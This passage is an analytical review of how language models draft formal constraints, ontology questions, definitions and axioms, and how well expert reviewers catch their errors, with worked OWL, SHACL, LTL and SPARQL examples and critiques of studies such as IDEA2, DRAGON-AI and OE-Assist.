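# Language models that propose formal constraints and experts who select them: where the division of labour works and where it fails

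## Formal constraints, and the idea of having a model draft them

A formal constraint is a statement, in a language with exact semantics, that specifies which states, data or behaviours are allowed. Engineers use constraints to check satellite control software, programmers to catch faulty results while a program runs, and data managers to find incomplete records. Software applies a constraint exactly as written, even if the writer meant something else.

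For decades people wrote formal constraints by hand. Large language models can now draft them from ordinary text. In a growing number of projects, a model proposes candidate constraints, or the requirements behind them, and a person accepts, edits or rejects each one. That person is often an expert in the domain, such as medicine, chemistry or spacecraft, who may not be able to read the formal language. How well this works depends on which mistakes the person notices.

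### One hospital rule in three notations

Hospital patients are prone to blood clots in the veins, and the drugs that prevent clots can cause bleeding. NICE's *Venous thromboembolism in over 16s* (2018), a clinical guideline for England's health service, therefore recommends assessing all medical patients for both risks as soon as possible after admission or by the time of the first consultant review.

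An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them, and an axiom is one logical statement in it. In OWL, the usual web language for ontologies, the hospital's axiom could be:

```
MedicalPatient SubClassOf
    (hasAssessment some ClotRiskAssessment)
    and (hasAssessment some BleedingRiskAssessment)
```

"SubClassOf" means that everything of the kind on the left also fits the description on the right. "hasAssessment" is a relation between a patient and an assessment, and "some" means at least one. The axiom omits the timing because OWL has no operators for before and after. If a patient's record lists no assessment, reasoning software concludes that one exists and that nobody has entered it, instead of flagging the missing entry.

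To find the incomplete record, the hospital needs a data-validation rule. SHACL is a language for such rules; W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026) is the current working draft from the web's standards body, and the last finished version dates from 2017. A SHACL rule for the same purpose:

```
ex:MedicalPatientShape a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetClass ex:MedicalPatient ;
    sh:property [ sh:path ex:clotAssessment ;     sh:minCount 1 ] ;
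    sh:property [ sh:path ex:bleedingAssessment ; sh:minCount 1 ] .
```

The prefix "sh:" marks SHACL's vocabulary, and "ex:" marks the hospital's. The first line declares a shape, a named set of conditions. "targetClass" selects the records to check, "path" names a field in the record, and "minCount 1" requires at least one entry in that field. Both conditions apply to every medical patient.

Temporal logic brings the timing back. Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a history as a sequence of moments and adds a few operators to ordinary logic. G(x) means that x holds at every moment from now on. F(x) means that x holds now or at some later moment. "x U y" means that y holds sooner or later, and that x holds at every moment until then. For one patient's stay:

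```
G( admit → (¬review U (clot ∧ bleed)) )
```

Here "admit" is true at the moment of admission, and "review" is true at the moment of a consultant review. "Clot" and "bleed" each become true when the corresponding assessment is recorded, and stay true. The arrow means "if … then", ¬ means "not", and ∧ means "and". So whenever an admission occurs, no consultant review takes place until both assessments are on record.

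Programmers put similar conditions into code. An assertion must be true when the program reaches a given line, and a postcondition must be true of a function's result. An invariant must stay true throughout, such as the condition that no stored record has a review date earlier than its assessment dates. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, groups these as code contracts, which software can check while the program runs.

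NICE's recommendations are not mandatory and leave room for clinical judgement. Every formal version loses that flexibility, because its rules have no exceptions until somebody writes them in.

### Small changes that leave a rule plausible

Each row below alters a word or a symbol, and what remains still looks like a rule about clots and bleeding.

| Notation | Change | Who now slips through |
|---|---|---|
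| Ontology axiom | "some" becomes "only" | a patient with no assessments, since none of them is of the wrong kind |
| Validation rule | both conditions become alternatives ("or") | a patient with a clot assessment and no bleeding assessment |
| Temporal formula | "¬review U (…)" becomes "F(…)" | a patient whose assessments came a month after the review |
| Temporal formula | the opening G becomes F | everyone, because one moment without an admission is enough to satisfy it |

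Models do make mistakes of this kind. One satellite requirement calls for an "immediate" switch to the star tracker when a navigation signal has been missing for more than 12.8 seconds. In *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) show how a translation tool that works from the text alone turns "immediate" into F ("eventually"), so that a switch an hour later would satisfy the formula. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o translated an "unless" clause as plain negation where the engineers meant "until a condition occurs".

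*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) gives a subtler case, a requirement that permits a manual override except under two special conditions. A typical generated formula was, in effect, "if neither condition holds, then the override is permitted". This formula doesn't forbid the override when one of the conditions holds, because an "if … then" statement is automatically true whenever its first half is false. A system that wrongly allowed the override would therefore still satisfy the formula. Across six models, only 17% of first attempts at this requirement were correct.

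Sometimes the wording of the source changes slightly. In September 2025, NICE changed "admission" to "decision to admit" in its recommendation to start preventive drugs within 14 hours, and its *Update information* lists this as a minor change. The 14 hours now start at a different event, possibly hours earlier for someone waiting for a bed. A machine could not detect the error in a constraint drafted from the old page by checking the constraint alone.

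That limit applies generally. W3C defines a shape as well-formed if it breaks none of the syntax rules. If "at most zero entries" were added to the clot line of the validation rule, the shape would still be well-formed, although no patient's record could pass. A consistency check, which looks for any case that satisfies all the rules together, would catch this error. Every altered rule in the table passes both checks, but none expresses what NICE meant.

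Lahiri concludes that for this last question there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", though software can still help. He divides the question into soundness (the constraint rejects no correct behaviour) and completeness (it does reject incorrect behaviour), and estimates both by running the constraint against correct examples and deliberately corrupted ones. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a function that returns the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists, without duplicates, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". But an empty result always satisfied it, because it did not also require every common element to appear in the result. Automated testing found this flaw, which the experts had missed.

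### Why few people can write them

Whoever writes the hospital formula has to know both that the relevant deadline is a consultant review and how U differs from F. Ma and colleagues write that aerospace work likewise needs rare expertise in both control engineering and formal logic. According to Newcomb and Ochoa, organisations respond to the cost of this expertise by giving up formal analysis or limiting it to the few requirements that justify the expense. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of safety rules for AI agents, states that agents operate in far more fields than there are specialists in formal methods.

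Expert systems, the rule-based programs that dominated AI in the 1980s, already faced this problem, which researchers called the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts that experts often could not articulate the tacit knowledge behind their judgements, and that turning what they could articulate into rules took long collaboration with knowledge engineers. A model that translates text into notation addresses the second difficulty, and it helps with the first only if seeing a draft prompts experts to express knowledge they had left unspoken.

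Ontology builders have a partial remedy in competency questions, which are plain-language questions that a finished ontology must be able to answer, such as "Which assessments did this patient have before the first consultant review?" Domain experts can read these without training, but writing good ones is still hard. *Large Language Models for Ontology Engineering* (Li, Garijo and Poveda-Villalón, 2025) reviews 36 papers and lists writing competency questions among the tasks that researchers now give to models. In these papers, researchers use models as assistant engineers, stand-ins for domain experts or evaluators.

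### From source text to a rule in use

The workflow starts with source material, such as a guideline, a requirements document, a database schema or an interview. A model reads it and drafts candidate constraints. A person reviews the candidates and accepts, edits or rejects each one. Rejected candidates are discarded or sent back for redrafting, and accepted ones go into the ontology, validator or verification tool.

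In *IDEA2*, Watkiss-Leek, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) built a detailed version for competency questions. Their model extracts questions from the sources, splits compound ones into single questions and replaces particular names with general concepts. Software then removes near-duplicates. Experts vote to accept or reject each question on a shared web page, where they can also add tags and comments. If a question's votes add up to zero or less, the model receives it back with its history and the experts' comments, and rewrites it. The cycle repeats until the team reaches a stopping point, such as 90% approval or a fixed number of rounds. The stated aim is to spare experts "the manual authoring of requirements" so they can spend their time verifying.

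Reviewers can err by accepting an incorrect candidate, such as the "or" version of the hospital rule (a wrong acceptance), or by rejecting a correct one (a wrong rejection). In a loop like IDEA2's, a wrongly rejected question comes back for another round, while a wrongly accepted one leaves the queue and may never be checked again. The reviewers' detection rate is the share of incorrect candidates they reject.

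The other failure is a constraint that nobody proposed. NICE's recommendation also covers people who have waited 12 hours in accident and emergency without admission. Every formal version above starts from admission or from the category of medical patient, and the temporal formula does not cover someone still waiting. A reviewer could correctly approve that formula and the gap would remain. Coverage is the share of needed constraints that appear among the candidates, and accepting or rejecting candidates cannot raise it. The usual accuracy figures do not fully measure it either. Ma and colleagues count "missing" outputs, but only against the requirements listed in the document, so their count would not include a rule that the document's writers forgot. The overall result of review depends on all three kinds of error and on how many drafts were wrong to begin with.

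### The premises behind the arrangement

The argument for this division of labour has four premises: drafting constraints with a model takes little time or money, recognising a good constraint is easier than writing one, experts' time is the bottleneck, and the expert still decides which constraints to adopt. The first three are empirical, and the fourth is partly empirical.

There is fairly good evidence that models can draft formal constraints. Newcomb and Ochoa had six models translate 15 requirements five times each, producing 450 formulas. Without special training, the best model was correct on the first attempt 83% of the time and the weakest 63%, and these models are now about a year old or older. The most common error was leaving out part of the requirement. Ma and colleagues found that direct prompting worked much less well for aerospace requirements. GPT-4o, an even older model,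 got 27 of 76 right when prompted directly, and 67 when the researchers supplied a data dictionary and sentence templates. So experts may need to do considerable preparation before they can hand the drafting to a model.

Sampling more drafts helps only if somebody can identify a correct one. With five attempts, each model in Newcomb and Ochoa's test produced at least one correct formula for 87% to 93% of the requirements. But they note that identifying the correct formula would probably take some familiarity with temporal logic, which is in short supply. They recommend written explanations and timeline diagrams to help reviewers who lack it.

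The premise about recognition carries most of the weight, and I would have expected more direct evidence for it than there is.

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) compared how well students and researchers read and write LTL formulas. Depending on the group, 15% to 24% of answers were wrong when they put formulas into English, and 28% to 47% were wrong when they wrote formulas from English sentences. The researchers, all of whom had met LTL before, had the lowest error rate on both tasks.

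Reading was easier in every group, but even the researchers misread about one formula in seven. The study began when two of its authors heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, though the audience had some knowledge of the logic. Translating a formula into English is also a different task from judging a candidate formula. A reviewer already has the intended meaning in mind and sees a formula that resembles it, which could make a mismatch easier or harder to notice. Everyone in the study had some training in the notation, so the results do not carry over to a clinician who has none.

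Experts' time is the bottleneck in some projects but not in others. Watkiss-Leek and colleagues assume that it is in ontology work, which is reasonable because eliciting requirements takes many meetings between experts and engineers. Faster drafting saves less time when the slow part is agreeing on what the rule should be.

The software lets the expert reject a draft, but whether this changes outcomes is an empirical question. The main reason for doubt is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research and raises the plausible but untested concern that fluent language makes the bias worse. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring advice, quotes a formal definition that describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant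 information seeking" and separates two resulting errors. People make a commission error when they follow wrong advice, as an expert would by approving the "or" version of the hospital rule because the model suggested it. They make an omission error when they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, as an expert would by never asking about the patients still waiting in accident and emergency if no draft mentioned them.

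## Ontology requirements, definitions and axioms drafted by models and judged by experts

Domain experts can judge plain-language competency questions more easily than anything else a model might draft for an ontology. Watkiss-Leek and colleagues tested IDEA2, their workflow of voting and rewriting, on two sets of these questions. If experts accept bad competency questions, they are unlikely to do better with axioms.

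### Two trials of IDEA2

AnIML is a file format for experimental data in chemistry and biology. It had no written requirements, so the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro draft competency questions from the format's technical specification, whose core document alone is about 2,500 lines long. The model produced 103 questions, and four experts from the consumer-goods company Unilever, with two to ten years' experience of the format, voted on them.

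The experts accepted 98 of the 103 questions (95.1%) in the first round. The model used their comments to rewrite the other five, and the experts accepted three of these in the second round and one in the third, bringing the total to 102. The paper gives a lower final acceptance rate of 92.7% because it divides the 102 acceptances by the 110 reviews instead of the 103 questions.

The experts rejected "What result blueprints are defined for a technique?" as ambiguous. Their comments led to "What are the names of the result definitions specified by a technique?", which they accepted. Any reader who knows the format would notice the problem with the first wording. A clearly worded question based on a misreading of the specification would be a harder test of their review.

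The experts' instructions did cover that case. They were to reject a question if the source did not support it, if it named technical details instead of concepts, or if it was unclear or combined several questions. But the researchers had planted no errors among the 103, so the trial gives no detection rate. If the model wrote 98 good questions and five bad ones, the experts may have judged perfectly. If it wrote 80 good ones and the experts let 18 bad ones pass, the acceptance rate would be the same 95.1%. (The OE-Assist study, with ontology engineers as reviewers, did include suggestions that the researchers knew to be wrong.)

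The time the experts took is weak evidence of how closely they looked. The first round lasted 23.33 minutes per expert on average, or about 14 seconds for each of the 103 questions. The paper instead reports 0.58 minutes per question, or 35 seconds, which does not match the session time. The same mismatch appears in every other round. In one, experts spent six minutes on five questions, or 1.2 minutes each, but the paper reports 2.93. The researchers may have measured the two times differently, but they do not explain the discrepancy.

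Either figure leaves enough time to read a question and notice that it is garbled, but hardly enough to look anything up in a 2,500-line specification. One expert said the review had revealed features of AnIML they had not known about. That is a benefit, but it also means this expert was judging some questions about parts of the format that were new to them.

The heritage trial started with 23 questions about a museum's collection system that reviewers had rejected in an earlier study. People had written 11 of them and models had written 12. Gemini rewrote all 23, and three heritage experts accepted 16 (69.6%). The experts commented on the other seven, Gemini rewrote them again, and the experts accepted six.

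Watkiss-Leek and colleagues credit the comments, because the first rewrite had little or no feedback to work from. That is plausible, but seven questions is a small sample, and the study had no comparison group of questions rewritten a second time without comments. The experts also saw each question's original wording, the votes against it and the earlier complaints, so they were checking whether the model had fixed a known fault, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

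Repeated rounds also give an error that rewriting never removes several chances to pass review. Suppose reviewers catch such an error four times out of five. Over three independent rounds, the chance that they miss it at least once and accept the question is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Real rounds are not independent, since an expert who has spotted a flaw will look for it again, so the actual risk should be lower, but it still grows with every round.

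### Agreement when nearly every vote is a yes

When a study has no planted errors, researchers often use agreement between reviewers as a sign of quality. In the AnIML trial, pairs of experts cast the same vote 89.8% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.177, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The two numbers are compatible because 93.4% of all votes were acceptances. Imagine two reviewers who vote without reading, each accepting at random 93.4% of the time. Both accept in 87.2% of cases (0.934²) and both reject in 0.4% (0.066²), so they agree in about 87.7% of cases. Measures such as alpha ask how much of the remaining distance the real reviewers covered:

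```
(observed − chance) / (1 − chance)
(0.898 − 0.877) / (1 − 0.877) ≈ 0.17
```

This is the formula for Fleiss' kappa, which the paper puts at 0.176. Alpha adds a small correction for sample size.

Watkiss-Leek and colleagues answer that the lopsided votes lower alpha, and they also report Gwet's AC1, which is 0.884. AC1 uses the same formula as alpha but estimates chance agreement differently. For these yes-or-no votes, the estimate is 2 × 0.934 × 0.066, or 12.3%, and it shrinks as the votes become more one-sided.

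| | AnIML | Heritage |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that were acceptances | 93.4% | 70.0% |
| Reported raw agreement | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.177 | 0.843 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.884 | 0.885 |

The heritage trial's 90.0% seems to be the share of reviews in which all three experts agreed. Its other statistics imply that pairs of experts agreed 93.3% of the time. The two panels appear equally reliable when measured by AC1 but very different when measured by alpha.

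AC1 is a fair measure of whether these experts usually vote alike, but it cannot show whether they can tell a bad candidate from a good one. Four people who accepted everything unread would score a perfect 1 on AC1, while alpha would be undefined because their votes would not vary. Review is meant to find the few bad candidates, and the AnIML experts mostly disagreed on those.

The published figures even allow a reconstruction of the votes. If all four experts voted in all 110 reviews, only one pattern fits:

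| Votes to reject | Reviews | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | accepted |
| 1 | 12 | accepted |
| 2 | 7 | rejected, since a tie counts as a rejection |
| 3 | 1 | rejected |
| 4 | 0 | |

At least one expert objected in 20 reviews, and a majority objected in one. The voting pattern behind these counts may be slightly off, because the paper mentions one rewrite with a score of 3, which four votes cannot produce, so a vote may be missing.

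The votes alone don't show whether the objectors were more careful than the other reviewers or just fussier. Watkiss-Leek and colleagues acknowledge that a majority vote can hide real ambiguity in a requirement, and suggest sending contested questions to a moderated discussion. On these numbers, that would have meant discussing about 20 reviews, which seems manageable.

### Blind scores for drafted definitions

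*Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)* (Toro, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that completes partly written ontology entries. In this older experiment, unlike in either IDEA2 trial, reviewers judged human work mixed in with the model's drafts and did not know which was which. The models date from 2023, so their scores are outdated, but the findings about reviewers are still relevant.

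Suppose an editor wants to add "hydroxyprolinuria", a condition in which the urine contains too much of the amino acid hydroxyproline. The tool has already converted every existing term into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It retrieves the closest terms, ten by default, including entries such as "cystathioninuria". It also reorders the results for variety, so that they include the chemical "hydroxyproline" from a separate chemistry ontology.

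These entries go into the prompt as worked examples, each pairing a name with its finished entry. The model writes a definition and a set of relationships for the new term in the same form. The software then deletes any relationship that points to a nonexistent term. The general technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches relevant material and gives it to the model before the model writes.

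Biomedical ontologies identify terms by number, such as CL:1001502 for a mitral cell, and language models tend to invent these numbers. The tool therefore replaces them with readable names before passing the terms to the model.

The researchers tested three models on ten ontologies covering subjects such as cells, anatomy, diseases, food and the environment. They used 50 terms from each ontology (40 from one) and, wherever possible, chose terms that editors had added after the two OpenAI models' training data ended. For nine of the ontologies, at least two editors or curators scored the definitions from 1 to 5, where 3 meant acceptable.

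| Source of the definition | Biological accuracy | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Human curators | 4.33 | 4.07 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.06 | 3.63 |
| GPT-4 | 3.97 | 3.57 |
| Nous-Hermes-13b | 3.78 | 3.39 |

The models' definitions were acceptable on average but clearly worse than the human ones, which were also imperfect. Better source material narrowed the gap. For three ontologies, the tool could also retrieve discussions from the public issue trackers where users request new terms. With these discussions, GPT-4's accuracy score on those ontologies rose from 4.04 to 4.24, compared with 4.44 for the curators.

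Reviewers could also rate their confidence in each judgement. When least confident, they scored human and model definitions about the same. As confidence rose, the gap in favour of the human definitions widened steadily (correlation 0.973). Toro and colleagues conclude that novice editors are easier to fool, and informally call this the "gaslighting effect" because several reviewers said they felt gaslit by the drafts.

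The finding is plausible and is some of the most direct evidence that the result of ontology review depends on the reviewer. But it is weaker than a correlation of 0.973 suggests. Reviewers rated their own confidence on a five-point scale, so the correlation probably summarises about five averages, and nobody measured their experience. Causation may also partly run the other way, since a reviewer who has just found a definite mistake will feel sure about giving a low score. An experiment that gave specialists and non-specialists the same definitions would separate these explanations.

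Even so, an approval from an unsure reviewer should carry little weight. IDEA2 counts all votes equally, although Watkiss-Leek and colleagues mention weighting them by expertise as a possible extension.

### Axioms are harder to draft

Definitions are for people. Software acts on the relationships and axioms, and here the quality of drafts varies enormously with the task.

DRAGON-AI did fairly well at proposing relationships between terms. When it used GPT-4 to propose that one term was a kind of another, about 89% of the proposals matched the ontology, and it found half of those relationships that the human editors had recorded. Across all relationship types, the figures were 80% and 51%. Toro and colleagues add that mismatches were frequently valid alternatives, since there is often more than one sensible way to model a domain.

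Models do much worse when they have only names to work from. In *Ontology Learning with LLMs*, Bakker, Di Scala and colleagues (2025) removed all 2,771 axioms from nine published ontologies and asked twelve models to restore the axioms from lists of class and property names. They scored the results by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of drafted axioms that match the original) and recall (the share of original axioms that the model drafted), so a model scores well only if both are high.

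| Axiom type | Example | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Subclass | every turtle is an animal | 0.359 |
| Subproperty | owning a turtle is a way of owning a pet | 0.106 |
| Disjointness | nothing is both a turtle and a dog | 0.095 |
| Domain | whoever owns a turtle is a person | 0.038 |
| Range | what a turtle owner owns, in this sense, is a turtle | 0.030 |

The ontology's subject mattered as much as the type of axiom. For subclass axioms, the average F1 was 0.642 on FOAF, an ontology of people and their social connections, and 0.218 on an ontology of music. FOAF covers everyday concepts, and because it appears in many papers, it may well have been in the models' training data. A company's internal ontology would have neither advantage.

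OpenAI's o1 had the best overall result, with a precision of 0.249 and a recall of 0.163. About three in four of its drafts matched no original axiom, so a reviewer would spend most of the time rejecting drafts. Even a perfect reviewer would end up with only about a sixth of the original axioms.

These scores understate what a model could offer today, because the newest model tested came out in April 2025 and the matching was strict. If an ontology states that a pizza is a food and a food is a thing, the draft "a pizza is a thing" counts as an error, even though it follows from the other two statements and an expert would consider it merely unnecessary.

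The contrast with DRAGON-AI probably comes from the information in the prompt, although the ontologies and the scoring also differed. Bakker and colleagues also gave some of their models examples, but these were generic, such as cats, animals and furniture, and barely helped. DRAGON-AI's examples came from the ontology under construction and showed how its editors model things. Much of what makes an axiom right is local convention, which class names alone do not reveal.

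Experts will reject axioms when the drafts are poor. Bakker and colleagues cite a study that predates large language models, in which Bühmann and Lehmann mined common axiom patterns from more than 1,300 ontologies and used them to propose additions. Experts considered 48.2% of the proposals useful. Experts therefore don't always approve machine output at the 95.1% rate at which they accepted IDEA2's questions. That higher rate may reflect better drafts, an easier kind of candidate, or less demanding reviewers.

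### What a reasoner catches, and what it lets through

A reasoner is a program that works out the consequences of an ontology's axioms and reports contradictions. It follows chains of inference that no reviewer would trace by hand, but it can find a contradiction only if the ontology already rules something out.

*The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics*, in which the editors of a widely used ontology of cell types describe their December 2025 release, reports that earlier versions stated that taste receptor cells are part of the tongue. The statement looks fine to anyone thinking of humans, but insects have taste receptor cells and no tongue.

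The editors now record which animal groups have which cells. To state that cumulus cells exist in humans, for instance, they add a short note, which software expands into an artificial class, "cumulus cells in humans", used only to detect misclassification. If someone later files cumulus cells under a type that occurs only in an unrelated group of animals, the class can have no members and the reasoner flags it.

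Most ontologies have few constraints that would expose such errors. *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions* (Feng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measures how this affects definitions drafted by models. Two small open models wrote definitions for terms in the Disease Ontology and in Uberon, an ontology of animal anatomy. A second step extracted relationships, such as "part of", from each definition. Software then checked whether everything named in the relationships existed in the ontology, and a reasoner looked for contradictions.

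The reasoner found no contradictions in the Disease Ontology drafts. This is only limited reassurance, because just 26 of the 11,454 terms in the 2023 release were involved in strong constraints such as disjointness. Uberon has more of these constraints, but the reasoner still flagged only 0% to 3% of the terms it checked, even in a test set of 973 terms that all had strong constraints.

Yet at most 21% of the drafted relationships in that test set matched the ones human curators had recorded. This figure predates any repairs, and some of the mismatches must be acceptable alternatives. But it is hard to believe that nearly all of them were, and the reasoner flagged almost nothing. The researchers had wanted to use HermiT, a more thorough reasoner, but it failed to finish even with 400 gigabytes of memory.

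The existence check caught far more. In the same test set, 52% of one model's first drafts either failed to parse or mentioned something not in Uberon. After up to five retries with error messages, that fell to 2.5%. But the definitions' word-overlap score with the curators' wording was 0.307 both before and after the retries. Word overlap is a crude measure and may miss some improvements, but a model can pass an existence check simply by naming something else that exists.

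Feng and colleagues illustrate the remaining problem with a definition that swaps the sphenoid bone, at the base of the skull, for the pterygoid bone. The definition is fluent and almost identical to the correct one. If an ontology contains both bones and no axiom rules out the wrong one, the definition will pass every automatic check, and only a reader who knows the anatomy can catch the error.

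A project at Siemens shows the same limit in axioms that the company wanted to use. Siemens assesses the risks of its AI systems with 33 yes-or-no questions and 63 rules, and experts apply the rules by hand. In *Automating AI Risk Profiling with LLM-Engineered OWL Axioms and Reasoning* (August 2026), Goyal, Kamath and Sunder had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate rules into axioms. One rule flags a risk of hallucination whenever a system contains an AI model and produces text, audio, images or video.

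The reasoner HermiT found the model's first version of such rules inconsistent. The second version was consistent but wrong, because it made any system that met the conditions a *kind of* hazard instead of linking the system to a hazard. A reasoner can't detect this error unless an axiom rules out a chatbot being a hazard. The team noticed it because they had described a fictional HR chatbot as a test case and knew what the reasoner should conclude about it.

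Another error was even harder to notice. The model labelled a system's output with the general category "Modality" instead of "Text", so the rules about text never applied. The reasoner correctly reported no hazard given that label, and nothing in its report showed that a warning was missing. Goyal and colleagues write that four of their five error types are not visible in the notation and that a formal reasoner is therefore essential. Their account of these last two errors supports putting more emphasis on human knowledge, because a person had to know the right answer to the test that the reasoner ran.

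The first prototype took hours instead of weeks, but every axiom needed at least one correction. In the final evaluation, 15 representative axioms gave the results that experts expected, both for the fictional chatbot and for a real voice assistant. These two test cases cover few of the possible combinations of answers to 33 yes-or-no questions. Of the 50 axioms in the final set, eight did not fire for the chatbot because it lacked the features that trigger them. Unless the voice assistant triggered them, nobody has seen these eight fire, and an axiom that could never fire would have passed the same test.

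Toro and colleagues (2023), in the preprint of the DRAGON-AI paper, proposed having models generate extra disjointness axioms so that reasoners could catch more errors in drafted terms. But disjointness was among the axiom types that models restored badly in Bakker and colleagues' benchmark, with an average F1 of 0.095. A wrong disjointness axiom makes the reasoner reject correct drafts, so experts would have to review these axioms as carefully as the drafted terms. That may still be worthwhile, since one general axiom can check thousands of terms.

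A reasoner cannot settle some choices in an ontology. The Cell Ontology used to class endothelial cells, which line the blood vessels, as a type of epithelial cell. Its editors still call that view defensible, but they changed the classification because most biologists treat the two as separate. Software then reclassified more than 40 cell types. Either version can be consistent, so choosing between them requires knowing how biologists use the words.

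### Curators reviewing model-written edits

The Cell Ontology also uses expert review of model drafts beyond the pilot stage. When someone requests a new term, an editor decides whether it belongs. A literature-search model drafts a definition with references, and the editor checks the references and removes claims they do not support. An AI agent, GitHub Copilot, then writes the formal edit. Automatic checks run, and a human curator reviews the edit and revises it with the agent until it is ready to merge.

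Here the expert sees a candidate at several points, and much of the thinking happens before the agent writes any axiom. Experts in IDEA2 instead start from the model's finished questions. The model's framing should therefore influence the expert less here than in IDEA2, although no experiment has compared the two on the same ontology.

The editors had merged 73 of the agent's edits by the time of writing. They do not report how many they rejected or how much they corrected, so the count is evidence that the process works in practice but doesn't measure how often the editors detect errors. They currently give the agent only well-defined tasks.

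The ontology also includes longer background descriptions of cell types, which a model writes and experts review before the editors see them. The editors had accepted 434 of 607 (71%) and had yet to review the rest, so the 71% measures progress rather than quality. They reject a description only if it contains clear errors or merely lists subtypes. This standard is low but sensible, because no software draws conclusions from these descriptions.

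Two of the editors' tools address weaknesses that the experiments exposed. On request, software posts a readable summary of what an edit changes, including how it alters the automatic classification of other cells. A reviewer can then see an axiom's consequences without working them out from the notation. At Siemens, this kind of summary would have shown that a chatbot was being classified as a hazard.

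The other tool, CLARA, is an agent that splits a draft into separate claims and checks each against the cited papers. In a pilot with 689 claims, its precision and recall both exceeded 0.9. The editors plan to run it on every proposed edit before a person reviews it. This directly addresses the problem of the 14-second review, because hurried reviewers skip looking things up. It can also create a new problem if curators treat a clean report as a reason not to read the edit. The editors cite the DRAGON-AI finding about low-confidence reviewers as a reason to keep expert review.

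Newer models may be able to take on more of the experts' work. In *Frontier LLM-based agents can overcome the ontology curation bottleneck for natural phenotypes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came close to matching the best performers at describing organisms' traits with existing ontology terms. In the original study, human curators could also ask for a new term when the ontology lacked a concept. The agents used ontologies that already contained those additions, so they were not tested on noticing missing concepts.

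*AI semantics for biomedical data integration* reports that agents outperform human curators on routine tasks, which include extracting synonyms and writing consistent definitions. On such tasks, a curator who edits the agent's draft could make it worse. The paper proposes leaving routine work to agents and having experts make the decisions that need knowledge of biology and ontology design.

For *Ontology Engineering with Large Language Models* (2025), García-Fernández, Verhoosel and colleagues interviewed 11 specialists, ten of them ontology engineers. The interviewees listed long debates with stakeholders among the main problems of their work, but they also feared that models would erode the collaboration and shared understanding that building an ontology produces. Those debates are also where stakeholders develop that understanding. An ontology is partly an agreement about what words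 mean, and people who vote separately on a web page can approve the same sentence while understanding it differently.

Over time, the checks on drafts can become less reliable because they depend on an ontology that earlier drafts helped to build. Software looks up drafted terms in the ontology to test whether they exist, and a reasoner tests new axioms against the old ones. *AI semantics for biomedical data integration* relies on ontologies as trusted ground truth in this way, but concedes that this assumption is open to challenge once agents help to write them. If a curator wrongly accepts a drafted axiom, later drafts that share its mistake will pass, and the reasoner may flag correct ones.

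## Ontology engineers checking an ontology with right and wrong suggestions

The IDEA2 trials could not show how many bad candidates the experts let through, because nobody knew which candidates were bad. *Large Language Models Assisting Ontology Evaluation* (Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong. Nineteen ontology engineers from eight institutions judged whether ontologies could answer given competency questions. For half of the questions, they also saw a language model's opinion from a system called OE-Assist.

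Here the model proposed a verdict on an existing ontology instead of drafting part of a new one. The reviewer still started with a plausible answer on the screen and could accept or overrule it.

### One task

Engineers test an ontology against a competency question by trying to write the question as a database query, usually in SPARQL. W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026) defines SPARQL for data stored as three-part statements, such as "Eva, teaches, the autumn logic class". A query is a pattern of such statements with gaps, and the software returns whatever fills them. The ontology "models" the question if somebody could write a query that returns the expected answer.

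Lippolis (2025), in *Enhancing Knowledge Engineering with LLMs*, a seminar talk, gives an example. The background story is that different teachers give university courses, and the question is "What courses did Eva teach in this period?" The ontology has a class for teachers, a class for courses, and a class for each occasion on which somebody gives a course. The start and end times belong to the occasion. With Eva and a period filled in, the query looks like this:

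```
SELECT ?course
WHERE {
  ?course   ex:isPresented  ?occasion .
  ex:Eva    ex:teaches      ?occasion .
  ?occasion ex:start ?from ;
            ex:end   ?to .
  FILTER ( ?from <= "2025-12-31"^^xsd:date &&
           ?to   >= "2025-09-01"^^xsd:date )
}
```

SELECT lists what the query returns, and words that begin with a question mark are gaps for the query to fill. FILTER keeps only the occasions that overlap autumn 2025. The ontology contains every link the query needs, so the right verdict is "yes".

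Suppose the ontology linked teachers directly to courses and attached the dates to the course. A model could still write a query that runs and uses only names from the ontology. But if Eva taught logic in 2023 and a colleague taught it in 2025, the query would wrongly list logic among Eva's courses for 2025. A reviewer should answer "no" to this query, but one who only checks that its names occur in the ontology will miss the error.

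In the experiment, each participant had the story and the question on one side and the ontology on the other, open in the ontology editor Protégé. In the assisted half, they also saw the model's "yes" or "no" and its query. For each question, they answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" and rated the difficulty from 1 to 5. They had up to 20 minutes for each set of ten questions. The researchers varied which half came first and showed each question equally often with and without a suggestion.

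The test used 20 complex questions, ten of which the ontologies modelled. The suggestions came from OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, and about 70% were right, or 14 of the 20. The six wrong ones were the model's own mistakes, which makes the test more realistic than one with invented errors, since those might be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

### The effect of right and wrong suggestions

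| Questions | Accuracy without the suggestion | Accuracy with the suggestion | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model was right | 70.46% | 83.18% | +12.72 |
| Model was wrong | 71.93% | 43.86% | −28.07 |
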